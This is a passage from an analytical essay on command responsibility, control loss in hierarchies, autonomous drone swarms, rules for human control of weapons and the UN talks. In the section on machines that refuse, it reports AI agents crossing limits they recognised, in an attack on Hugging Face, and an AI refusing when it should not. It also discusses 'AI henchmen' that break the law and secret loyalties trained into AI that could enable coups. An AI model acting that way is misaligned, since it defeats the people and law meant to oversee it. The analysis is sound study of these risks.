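Each layer is also another place where an order can go wrong. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, built a model of how these losses add up. He assumed that a subordinate carries out only a fraction α of what a superior intends. In an organisation with *n* levels, counting both the top and the bottom, the fraction of the top person's intentions that the bottom level carries out is

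control kept = α^(*n*−1)

and the loss of control is 1 − α^(*n*−1).

The army with a span of five has 11 levels, including the soldiers. If everyone carries out 95 per cent of what their superior intends, the soldiers carry out 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, of what the general intends. The general then loses about 40 per cent of his control, even though every officer's direct subordinates do nearly everything he wants.

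Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, explain that a wider span reduces the number of layers but leaves each superior with less time per subordinate, so it can either increase or decrease overall control. With a span of ten, the general would keep α^7 of his control, where α is the share kept at each layer. This is more than 60 per cent if α is above about 93 per cent.

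Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or picture along a chain. In one, 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, starting from a picture of an owl, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. People in such chains were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

The model assumes that nobody further down the chain corrects an earlier mistake, but real armies can reduce the damage with written orders and inspectors who bypass the chain. Economists also disagree about whether loss of control limits how large an organisation can grow. Goubko and Mishin describe later models in which the answer depends on how superiors monitor their subordinates, and at least one in which a firm's profits keep rising with its size. The model also treats a soldier who digs a trench in the wrong place the same as one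 who shoots a prisoner, because both depart from the general's intentions. Losing 40 per cent of control therefore doesn't mean that 40 per cent of soldiers commit crimes.

Drones might do better than soldiers by Williamson's measure. A commander could send the same order directly to 10 million drones, so errors would not build up through layers of command. But if the drones misunderstood the order, they might all misunderstand it in the same way, with no sergeant in the village to notice that it made no sense there. An army may be worse at carrying out its general's wishes, but it has 2.4 million supervisors who can see when something is wrong and report it.

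### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

The modern law of command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for some of their subordinates' crimes, grew out of the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita. He commanded Japan's army in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War, when Japanese troops killed tens of thousands of civilians. His lawyers argued that he had neither ordered the killings nor known of them, and that American attacks had broken his communications. An American military commission convicted him in December 1945 of failing to control his troops. The Supreme Court let the conviction stand in *In re Yamashita* (1946), and he was executed within weeks. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that the United States had done its best to destroy Yamashita's control over his army and then condemned him for lacking it.

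The case left unclear how much a commander had to know. Later treaties were more precise. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, follows the rule from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, through the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, to Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. The versions differ in detail but share the same elements:

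- The commander had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crimes.
- The commander knew about the crimes or failed to learn of them when the law expected it. Under Article 28, it is enough that a military commander "should have known". A civilian superior must have known or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes.
- The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish them.

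The law is therefore inconsistent with the strict version of premise 1, under which a person is responsible for an act only if they know about it and can affect it as it happens. A general can be guilty because he ignored reports that his troops were killing prisoners, even if he didn't know who any of the victims were.

The law requires a commander to do what is reasonable from where he is, which may be less when he is far away. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, for crimes his militia committed in the Central African Republic. The trial judges defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or repress crimes or to refer them to the authorities. The signs they listed included the power to issue orders and see them followed, to discipline or replace troops, and to send them into an area or withdraw them. The appeal judges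 acquitted Bemba in 2018, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country.

### When the subordinates are machines

Some lawyers argue that a commander's relationship with autonomous weapons closely resembles his relationship with soldiers, since he can withdraw them, replace them, or restrict where and when they operate. Spadaro replies that a commander can do the same with every weapon, including a missile, which nobody considers a subordinate. She interprets effective control as a relationship between people, because signs of it such as promotion and discipline make no sense for machines.

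Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) raises the more practical difficulty that it becomes nearly impossible to show a commander had effective control once a weapon runs with the human out of the loop. How difficult this is depends on the weapon. A commander who can ground a swarm with one signal has more material ability to stop it than most generals have to stop an angry regiment. A commander who launches drones he can't recall has that ability only until launch. Spadaro's objection applies to both commanders, because it concerns what counts as a subordinate.

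The knowledge requirement is easier to adapt to drones. A commander who has read test results in which the drones mistook ambulances for troop carriers should know what will happen near a hospital, just as a general should know what to expect from a unit with a record of looting. But the commander of the drones may have fewer ways to find out what they have done, because a swarm has no soldiers, chaplains or junior officers, who sometimes report what they have seen.

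Preventing further harm may be easier with machines than with soldiers, because engineers can correct a fault in every drone at once, but commanders can't punish a machine. This matters because, according to *War Torts*, the doctrine of command responsibility grew from a desire to address the guilt of superiors who fail to prevent war crimes or to deter them by punishing the culprits. Spadaro points out that the threat of punishment, which can restrain soldiers when training isn't enough, has no effect on drones.

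The largest legal obstacle is that command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A war crime requires a mental element, such as intending to kill civilians, and Spadaro argues that a machine can't have one, so the commander isn't liable for a subordinate's crime however many civilians the drones kill. She finds a similar difficulty if prosecutors treat the drones' human operator as the subordinate, because the operator may not have intended the deaths either.

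The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) says that the law of war binds a commander who employs a drone swarm just as it binds one who orders an artillery strike. If he sends drones to kill civilians, he commits the crime himself, and a prosecutor doesn't need to rely on command responsibility.

A careless commander is harder to convict as the person who committed the crime, because prosecutors at the International Criminal Court normally have to prove intent and knowledge under Article 30. Justice in Conflict calls this requirement a deeper obstacle. Article 28 is less demanding because it also covers a military commander who should have known about his soldiers' crimes. Replacing those soldiers with drones could therefore leave prosecutors without the rule they use against careless commanders.

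How often this happens will depend on how armies use their machines. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that many states are combining people with military AI rather than fielding fully automated weapons. Officers in such forces have human subordinates, whose crimes Article 28 still covers. Spadaro also thinks that even where the doctrine can't support a conviction, it remains a useful guide to what a commander must do to prevent war crimes when autonomous weapons are in use.

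### Soldiers who refuse

The law's requirement that subordinates be human fits a common view of what soldiers contribute: they understand their orders, are responsible for what they do, and can refuse. Amodei made a similar point when he told CBS News that the military chain of accountability assumes human common sense.

According to Spadaro, military training assumes that soldiers have common sense, can apply general rules to new situations and have a basic morality. She says autonomous weapons lack common sense and morality. The gap between soldiers and AI systems in applying rules, at least, is narrowing, because current systems can work out with some reliability what a general instruction requires in a situation nobody described to them.

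Soldiers' responsibility for their own actions seems a more lasting difference. Spadaro cites Peter Asaro's view that an officer can hand authority over the use of force to another responsible person, while keeping a duty to oversee that person, but can't hand it to a machine. So when a soldier kills unlawfully, there is usually somebody to blame. But this doesn't explain why the general is also to blame. If anything, the general is less closely linked to a killing by a soldier who makes his own choices than to one by an obedient drone.

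Soldiers can also refuse illegal orders. In a poll of 818 serving American troops reported by UMass Amherst (2025), 80 per cent understood that they had a duty to uphold the constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them. Just over 40 per cent gave specific examples of orders they would feel compelled to disobey, according to Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025). The most common example, which 26 per cent gave unprompted, was an order to harm civilians.

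These figures measure what troops say when nobody is giving them an order. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab that ran the poll, calls it a "murkier question" whether they would actually disobey, according to UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. The military conditions troops to obey and doesn't train them in legal nuances, but a court can convict them for obeying a "manifestly unlawful" order, according to the researchers' article in Minnesota Lawyer (2025).

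Reliable rates of refusal in real operations are hard to find, and the My Lai massacre in Vietnam shows why a single rate might mislead anyway. American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers there in March 1968. Some soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers to protect them. He saved some lives, but enough other soldiers obeyed for the killing to go on for hours.

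Even a low rate of refusal could stop an unlawful order in a long chain of command. Suppose each person has a 5 per cent chance of refusing the order, and it has to pass through ten people, including the soldier who carries it out. The chance that all ten obey is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Williamson's model uses the same calculation but counts the loss of control as a drawback, whereas here it is a protection. The protection is weaker if people obey because those around them do, or if a general gives the order directly to a captain he trusts.

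Refusal also affects the general's own responsibility. Once an officer tells him that an order is illegal, he can no longer claim he did not realise it. An army that always obeyed him would carry out more of his bad orders and give him fewer warnings.

### Machines that refuse

AI agents may also be able to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers can. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should require AI agents to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, especially when they work for governments. A law-following agent would be loyal to the person it works for but would refuse to break the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever the benefit to its principal outweighs the risk of getting caught.

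An AI henchman resembles the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who cares about the law only because of the penalties. But the henchman wouldn't even fear punishment for itself, since a court can't send it to prison. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about such agents in government, where they might one day seek warrants, read tax records or operate drones, and where legal immunities often protect officials and the state after the fact. They reply to pessimists that bad agents, unlike bad people, are avoidable, because people design agents and can decline to deploy the ones that fail.

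Earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this assumption is out of date because AI systems can already read laws in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that before a government gives agents power, it should verify that they will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

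Verification matters because an agent can recognise a limit and still cross it, as OpenAI's agents often did when they attacked Hugging Face. An agent could also refuse when it shouldn't, which the Pentagon said it feared about Claude. Human soldiers make both mistakes too, so the relevant comparison is with how soldiers behave under pressure, which the polls don't measure.

A thousand soldiers also vary more than a thousand copies of one AI system. If each soldier has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing an order, about 50 of them will refuse. If a thousand drones all run the same model and judge the order's legality in the same way, there is a 5 per cent chance that all of them will refuse and a 95 per cent chance that none will.

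Another objection is that a machine's refusal adds a safeguard without adding a responsible person. Suppose a commander orders police to fire on peaceful protesters. If an officer obeys, a court can try both of them, but if a drone obeys, the court can try the commander and perhaps look for a designer. Tracing might lead to the person who decided how the drone should treat illegal orders, but that person made a general decision, possibly years earlier, and never considered this order.

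O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents without making them full legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the legal precedents for this arrangement and whether engineers can make agents comply. Such duties would let a court find that a drone itself had broken the law. They might also ease Spadaro's problem, since a machine that can break the law is closer to a subordinate who can commit a crime, though judges would still have to decide what counts as a machine's intention. But a finding against a drone would give the victims nobody who could feel guilty or serve a sentence.

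The objection shows that law-following machines can't replace soldiers as people to blame. It is much weaker as a defence of the five-step argument, which is about the person at the top. If drones refuse an order and report why, their commander learns something he wouldn't have learned from drones that simply obeyed, and he becomes more responsible if he then looks for another way to carry out the order. At present he may not get much of this help. Spinellis thinks an AI agent, unlike a conscientious employee, is often unlikely to hesitate, object or report an ethical concern.

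AI supervisors might fill some of the missing layers, but Blycha and colleagues ask what the chain of command among AI agents would be, and what the legal position is when an agent exceeds its authority. In an army, each layer has a person who can be put on trial.

### How many people a ruler needs

The 2.4 million supervisors in the army also limit what its general can do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need. One person or a small group could then take over a country, using machines to do the work of soldiers and officials. They also warn that developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, so that an army that seemed to serve the state would obey someone else at a critical moment.

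O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar argument. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the military, the police and the bureaucracy, and the people in them may refuse to help. Ordinary workers can also resist by making the economy less worth seizing. On this view, the imperfect loyalty of human subordinates is a significant safeguard against tyranny.

My Lai suggests that soldiers' refusal to follow orders is an unreliable safeguard when a few dozen armed men face unarmed villagers. It should work better against a coup, which needs far more people to cooperate for longer, while the outcome is still in doubt. An officer who thinks the coup may fail has a moral reason to refuse and also a selfish one, the fear of being on the losing side, which would not restrain a drone.

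Law-following drones would help if they refused to arrest a legislature or fire on voters. They would help less against a leader who first got the law changed, and not at all if someone had secretly trained them to make an exception. The protection they offer also depends on who can alter them. A general who wanted human soldiers to accept illegal orders would have to persuade or replace many of them, but one software update might be enough to make 10 million drones comply.

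Blaming a ruler who seized power with such an army would achieve little unless somebody could arrest and try him. Yamashita was tried because Japan had lost the war, and Bemba because Belgian police arrested him on an international warrant. If machines that obeyed only the ruler had replaced the police, he could be guilty of everything they did and still never be tried.

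## Drone swarms in use and the rules for controlling them

No army has anything close to the 10 million drones in Amodei's example. The best-documented group that one operator has directed in combat had three drones. Reports of larger groups come from exercises, company tests and state television.

| Group | Drones per operator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Swarmer, Ukraine | 3 | Reported combat use |
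| Swarmer, Ukraine | Up to 25 | Tests, according to the company |
| OFFSET, United States | More than 100 robots, some simulated | Field exercise with published results |
| National University of Defence Technology, China | More than 200 | Test shown on state television |

### Combat, tests and television

Many large drone attacks do not involve swarms. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper for the European Union's network of arms-control institutes, uses "swarm" only for groups whose members coordinate with one another. In June 2025 Ukraine struck airbases across Russia with about 100 small drones, but the Lieber Institute notes that each one reportedly had its own pilot, so they would not count as a swarm under this definition.

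Israel's army reportedly used the first combat swarm in Gaza in 2021, to track down Hamas groups firing rockets. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article reprinted from The Economist, it is unclear how those drones communicated. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the coordination the drones did and how much their operators did.

Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, Ukraine, makes a system called Pasika ("apiary"). Its drones fly themselves to a chosen area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator orders them to strike targets he has identified. A National Guard operator says Pasika has worked well against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones to stop.

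Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, hands over more of the work to its drones. Its first reported success, in September 2025, used one scout and two bombers under a single operator. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers engage it automatically. The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025) reports a crew of three, made up of a planner, a drone operator and a navigator, for a job that would otherwise take nine people. With three drones, that was still one person per drone. The company says it has since tested groups of up to 25 drones.

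Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because it is hard to build radio networks that let so many drones share data. In March 2026 Russian commentators described a Ukrainian attack with 300 to 400 drones, and The Straits Times suggests that the attack may have involved swarms. That is a guess, because how many people flew the drones can't be inferred from the number of drones.

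The public evidence on American swarms comes from exercises and demonstrations, of which OFFSET is still the best documented. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video from a newer programme, Swarm Forge, in which several small drones hit targets in quick succession using software from the company Auterion. The operator selects a target and the software carries out the rest of the attack. If the enemy shoots down one drone, another takes over its target.

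The largest claim comes from China, where the state broadcaster CCTV showed a test by a military university in which one soldier could supposedly control more than 200 drones (Rediff, *One operator, 200 drones*, 2026). DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, calls the test a milestone and reports that several vehicles launched the drones at the same time. Both reports rely on the broadcast, and neither offers independent evidence of what the soldier did. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes another Chinese system, whose command vehicle can reportedly manage 96 drones. CCTV compared this to one person flying 100 kites on a single string, though a command vehicle may hold several people.

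Even if the figure of 200 is right, it means little by itself. In 2024 a light show in Shenzhen used a single computer to fly more than 10,000 drones, but those drones followed paths planned in advance, made no decisions and faced no enemy interference. A useful comparison between swarms would include what the drones decided for themselves and what the operator could still change.

### Why armies want swarms

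The Straits Times reports that even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, unless it follows a preset path. An army that is short of soldiers can buy drones much faster than it can train crews. Its existing crews are also in danger, because they often work near the front, and a specialist Russian unit, Rubicon, hunts Ukrainian drone operators. Having one operator control ten drones puts fewer people at risk than having ten pilots fly them.

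Jamming is the other main reason for using autonomous navigation. A pilot who steers by video loses the drone when the enemy blocks its radio signal, often in the last seconds before impact. Kateryna Bondar estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the number of drones an army uses for each hit falls from nearly seven to fewer than two.

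Jamming is a reason to give each drone more autonomy, even one flying alone. Both armies have also got round jamming by flying drones on long fibre-optic cables, but each of these drones still needs a pilot. The stronger reasons for using swarms are the shortage of people and the need for many drones to arrive at once in some attacks.

### Where a person can decide

A commander's first decisions are the mission, the area and the types of target, all chosen before launch. Jamming affects these decisions least because the drones store them on board, although an enemy who fakes satellite signals can mislead a drone about its location. The decisions are also less reliable when drones spread over a wide area, because one set of instructions has to suit many different places and the commander's information about some of those places will be out of date before the drones arrive.

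When drones coordinate, the results of their instructions are harder to predict. Engineers can check that each drone meets its specification, but Verbruggen explains that this doesn't verify the behaviour of the group, which arises from how the drones respond to one another and to their surroundings. Programmers usually find the right settings through many experiments, mostly in simulations or laboratories. She expected commanders to rely on "playbooks" of ready-made tactics, as OFFSET's commanders later did. A playbook reflects its designers' intentions, and they may not have foreseen the commander's situation.

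A person can also approve each target after the drones find it. This needs a radio link that carries a picture to the operator and an order back. Jamming can cut the link, and spreading the drones out can slow it, because messages may have to pass from drone to drone. With software like Auterion's, the operator approves only the target, and the drones coordinate which of them attacks it and when. If a bus pulls up beside the target before the attack, he will have approved the attack without knowing the bus would be there.

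An operator needs the same link to call off an attack, and has less time to use it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 280 metres in ten seconds. Verbruggen cites researchers who think it might be difficult to abort a mission if a swarm starts to behave dangerously. Intervening can also make matters worse, because a swarm takes time to settle after each order, and repeated orders to regroup can break a scattered swarm into more pieces. Researchers call the skill of leaving the swarm alone "neglect benevolence", and it goes against most people's instincts in an emergency.

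If drones were designed to land or disable themselves when they lost contact, an enemy could stop their attacks by jamming the radio, and jamming was one of the reasons for making drones autonomous. Jamming would also stop the attacks if a person had to approve each target. Drones that carry on without contact can still attack when jammed, but nobody can call them back.

The way a swarm is organised involves a similar trade-off. In a centralised swarm, one leader or several layers of leaders assign the tasks. This makes the swarm's behaviour easier to plan, but leaves it vulnerable if it loses its leader. In a decentralised swarm, the drones vote, bid for tasks or react to their neighbours. This kind of swarm survives jamming better but is harder to predict. Even in a simple arrangement, a small fault can spread. Russia's V2U attack drones each have wings of a different colour to mark their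 place in the order of attack, and a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move ahead of its turn and take its followers with it.

The Lieber Institute argues that these design choices determine, long before launch, where a human can make a decision. If a person confirms each attack by a small team of drones, there is a record of who decided. If a large group succeeds whenever enough of its drones get through, nobody can tell from a single drone's conduct whether the operation was lawful. If the drones follow a leader, much depends on whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the other drones would do. If the design never required a human decision, a commander can't point to one afterwards. The officials who choose a swarm may therefore have more influence over who is responsible for its attacks than the officer who launches it.

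In 2019, Verbruggen thought operational military swarms were still a few decades away, but Ukraine was using small ones within six years. These are far simpler than the large, self-organising swarms that worried her most, so her warnings about unpredictable group behaviour only partly apply to them, though those about lost communication links apply fully.

### When approval becomes a formality

Air defence provides the longest record of people supervising weapons that can pick their own targets. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that decades of automation have left air defence operators with a small but extremely difficult job, watching a system they don't fully understand and judging within seconds whether it is wrong. They think real control requires an operator to understand how the system selects targets, know what is happening around it, and be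 able to question its conclusions.

One case is the American Patriot missile system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery, also with people in charge, killed an American navy pilot.

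More reliance on human judgement would not have prevented every such disaster. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Like the Patriot crews, who trusted a machine that was wrong, the *Vincennes* crew had very little time to check.

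Verbruggen cites a comparison of the Aegis and Patriot air defense systems that suggests design can affect how much control commanders have. Aegis commanders write rules for each mission that limit how the system may behave, and someone must insert a physical key before it can fire. Patriot operators choose among modes that the designers programmed. Aegis gives a commander more say beforehand, but that did not prevent the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

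The most disputed recent evidence comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham reported that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the army knew from a sample check that about one in ten identifications was wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were misidentified.

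The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to check that an attack would be lawful. This contradicts the officers' account of what Lavender was. On review times, the army described what its rules require, while the officers reported what they did, and only the army's own records could show how long the reviews took.

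A short review can be enough if someone has already examined the evidence properly. The officers' account is troubling because they said they didn't have to look at the intelligence behind the machine's choice. Checking that the target is male can't show whether the machine chose the wrong man.

American figures are less dramatic. An army targeting officer told Katrina Manson, for Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), that the Pentagon's Maven software let him sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The military says that Maven only suggests targets and that people make the decisions. The figures can't show whether the officer saved time on paperwork or on thinking about each target.

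Those times indicate how many drones one person could supervise by approving targets. Suppose each drone in a swarm finds a possible target every ten minutes. An officer who takes two minutes over each target can keep up with five drones. At 45 seconds per target he can keep up with 13, and at 20 seconds, 30. With a swarm of 200, he would have three seconds per target.

In Ukraine, people reportedly now approve targets earlier, or not at all. The operator of Swarmer's three drones makes his decision when the scout finds the target, and the bombers then carry out the strike. In 2023 Saker, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that its Scout drones had already attacked on a small scale without human oversight. Such arrangements remove the need to rush an approval, but they also mean that no one looks at the target just before the strike.

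None of these accounts reports how many wrong targets the reviewers rejected, which is the most important number. Without it, the review times are a warning sign but don't prove that the reviews were worthless.

### What the rules ask for

The main rules and proposals regulate the quality of human judgement, or the time, place and scale of an attack, but none sets a maximum number of weapons per operator.

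The Pentagon set out American policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. If they can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, they must stop or request further instructions.

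In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States said that what counts as an "appropriate" level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgement over the use of force is different from control over the weapon. On this view, an officer with good evidence that a valley contains only enemy armour could exercise enough judgement by deciding to send 200 drones there, even if he steered none of them.

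Large numbers can even reduce what the directive requires. It exempts certain human-supervised weapons from senior review if they defend bases and ships against attacks that come too fast or in overwhelming numbers. The exemption exists because a crew that had to approve each shot against 100 incoming missiles would probably be killed before it finished. It is easier to accept when the targets are missiles over the sea than it would be if they were people in a city.

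The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed stricter international rules in 2021, including a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, partly so that a person can judge each specific attack. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) repeats the request that governments restrict such weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. These objects remain military, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon.

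Limits of this kind reduce what a commander has to know. If drones may hunt only tanks, for half an hour, in two square kilometres that scouts have just searched, the commander can learn most of what matters before launch, and it makes little difference whether he sends 10 drones or 50. A limit on scale might restrict how many drones take part in an attack, but it would apply equally to 1,000 drones under one operator and 1,000 under 100 operators.

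In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose rules that would come closer to an actual cap. They build on a scale of control that runs from a person deliberating about every target to a weapon operating without human involvement after launch. They reject a single level for all weapons, but their default is one of the stricter levels. States could agree on exceptions by treaty, but only where less control would still be enough to prevent unlawful attacks, keep somebody accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives to moral agents.

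This default would limit swarms indirectly, because the number of drones that can usefully hunt for targets would depend on how fast a person can judge each target properly, as in the calculation above. An operator could still fly hundreds of drones that only carry supplies or take pictures. The default's weak point is enforcement, because an officer who approves a target every three seconds has formally complied. Inspectors would need to know how long reviews take and how often reviewers reject a target.

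### The UN talks

Governments have debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. A group of experts from member states spent three years working on the elements of possible new rules and adopted its report in September 2026.

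Some of the drafts would have directly affected large swarms. The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), asked states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects. It suggested limits on a weapon's types of target, its duration and area of operation, and the number of attacks it can make on its own. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists similar limits from the draft that delegates discussed at the start of September.

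The effect of a limit on attacks would depend on how lawyers count a swarm. The 2025 draft defined an autonomous weapon system as a combination of "one or more weapons" and other components, so 500 coordinated drones might be one system or 500. A limit of 20 attacks per system would allow the swarm 20 attacks if it were one system, while a limit of just one per system would allow 500 if each drone were counted separately.

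The experts' final report was weaker than the drafts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. After Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes, the final version omitted references to ethical considerations and to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Predictability matters more as a swarm grows, because a commander who can't watch the drones has to rely on knowing what they will do.

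Governments also disagree about what they accepted. Shortly before the report's adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia told a later meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

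In a clarification, the group's chair distinguished a specific group of targets that military staff have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation, from a category of targets within which the machine chooses. The report's definition covers weapons that choose targets within a category. It would therefore cover a swarm sent to find and destroy tanks, but it might not cover one sent to destroy a particular column of tanks, even if the drones divided the column among themselves.

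The convention's review conference took up the report in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year, and the month before, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity. Türkiye had already said in September that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding treaty, and under the consensus rule its objection alone could stop one.

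## Limits set before deployment, escalation and sampling

A commander would set most of the limits in the UN drafts, such as the types of target and the area a weapon may search, before launch. These limits are one possible answer to premise 4 of the five-step argument, which claims that nothing can replace direct supervision. A person can also have agents refer difficult decisions to someone, or check a random sample of the agents' work. Armies, hospitals and companies can all use these methods, which take far less attention than watching every agent.

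### Setting the rules in advance

Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that a person can control a weapon that nobody supervises after launch. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the *policy loop*, in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon applies them. Wood thinks people in the policy loop can have meaningful control even if nobody is in the firing loop.

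His main example is a weapon that finds tanks by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it only at night, when tanks may be moving but farmers are probably at home. He can require all its sensors to agree before it fires, give it a list of markings it must never attack, and have it switch itself off after an hour. Some limits need no software. For example, a weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city 50 miles away.

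Wood calls a system *will-extending* if it carries out what its user wanted in this way. He contrasts such systems with *will-offloading* ones, and his main example is software that recommends targets. Because of automation bias, an officer who approves the software's suggestions may be leaving the decision to the machine. On this view, that officer could have less control than one who thinks hard about the limits and then launches a weapon he can't call back.

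Wood's standard for control is low. He says someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls the gun, though negligently and criminally. This kind of control is enough to make the person blameworthy, so it counts against the five-step argument, but it doesn't make anyone nearby safer. Wood also assumes that users are competent and act in good faith, and that the weapon doesn't malfunction or learn new behaviour in the field.

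Limits take no longer to write for 10,000 weapons than for one, but limits strict enough for a few weapons may be too loose for thousands. If each weapon sent out at night has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a farmer working late, a commander who sends ten will probably kill no farmers, but one who sends 10,000 should expect to kill about ten.

### Directives and maps

Kate Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that a commander could work out the limits through an *advance control directive*, which would set out what autonomous systems may do when the commander can't intervene. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide.

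He would first rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down a fast system, such as a defence against cyberattacks, until people could follow each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol, so that people stayed alert. The directive would then list the missions it authorises, the terrain and weather it assumes, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what the system must record for later review.

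Devitt also borrows the medical idea of informed consent. She argues that a commander isn't morally responsible for what he signs if somebody with an agenda gave him only part of the facts. She suggests that senior commanders should understand the directive for each type of system under them, at least in summary, and accept ultimate responsibility for using it. The number of directives could then matter more than the number of machines. A commander might find 500 drones under one directive easier to answer for than 50 drones under 50 different ones.

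One set of rules may not suit a whole flight, because a drone can pass over a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy land within minutes. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, proposes dividing the battlefield map into cells. Commanders would give each cell a risk rating and a maximum level of autonomy for a set period, and each drone would have its own certified rating. Over empty ground, a drone with a suitable rating could attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only drones with a higher rating could do so, and the rest would need a human decision.

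The drone would carry the map and a clock, so it could change mode at a boundary without a radio signal. When the map expired, the drone would switch to its most restrictive mode until it received a new one. If maps expired after an hour, a drone that missed an update, such as the one marking the villagers' barn as off limits, could use its old map for at most an hour. But jamming would then stop the attacks by blocking new maps, as it would with drones designed to land when they lose contact.

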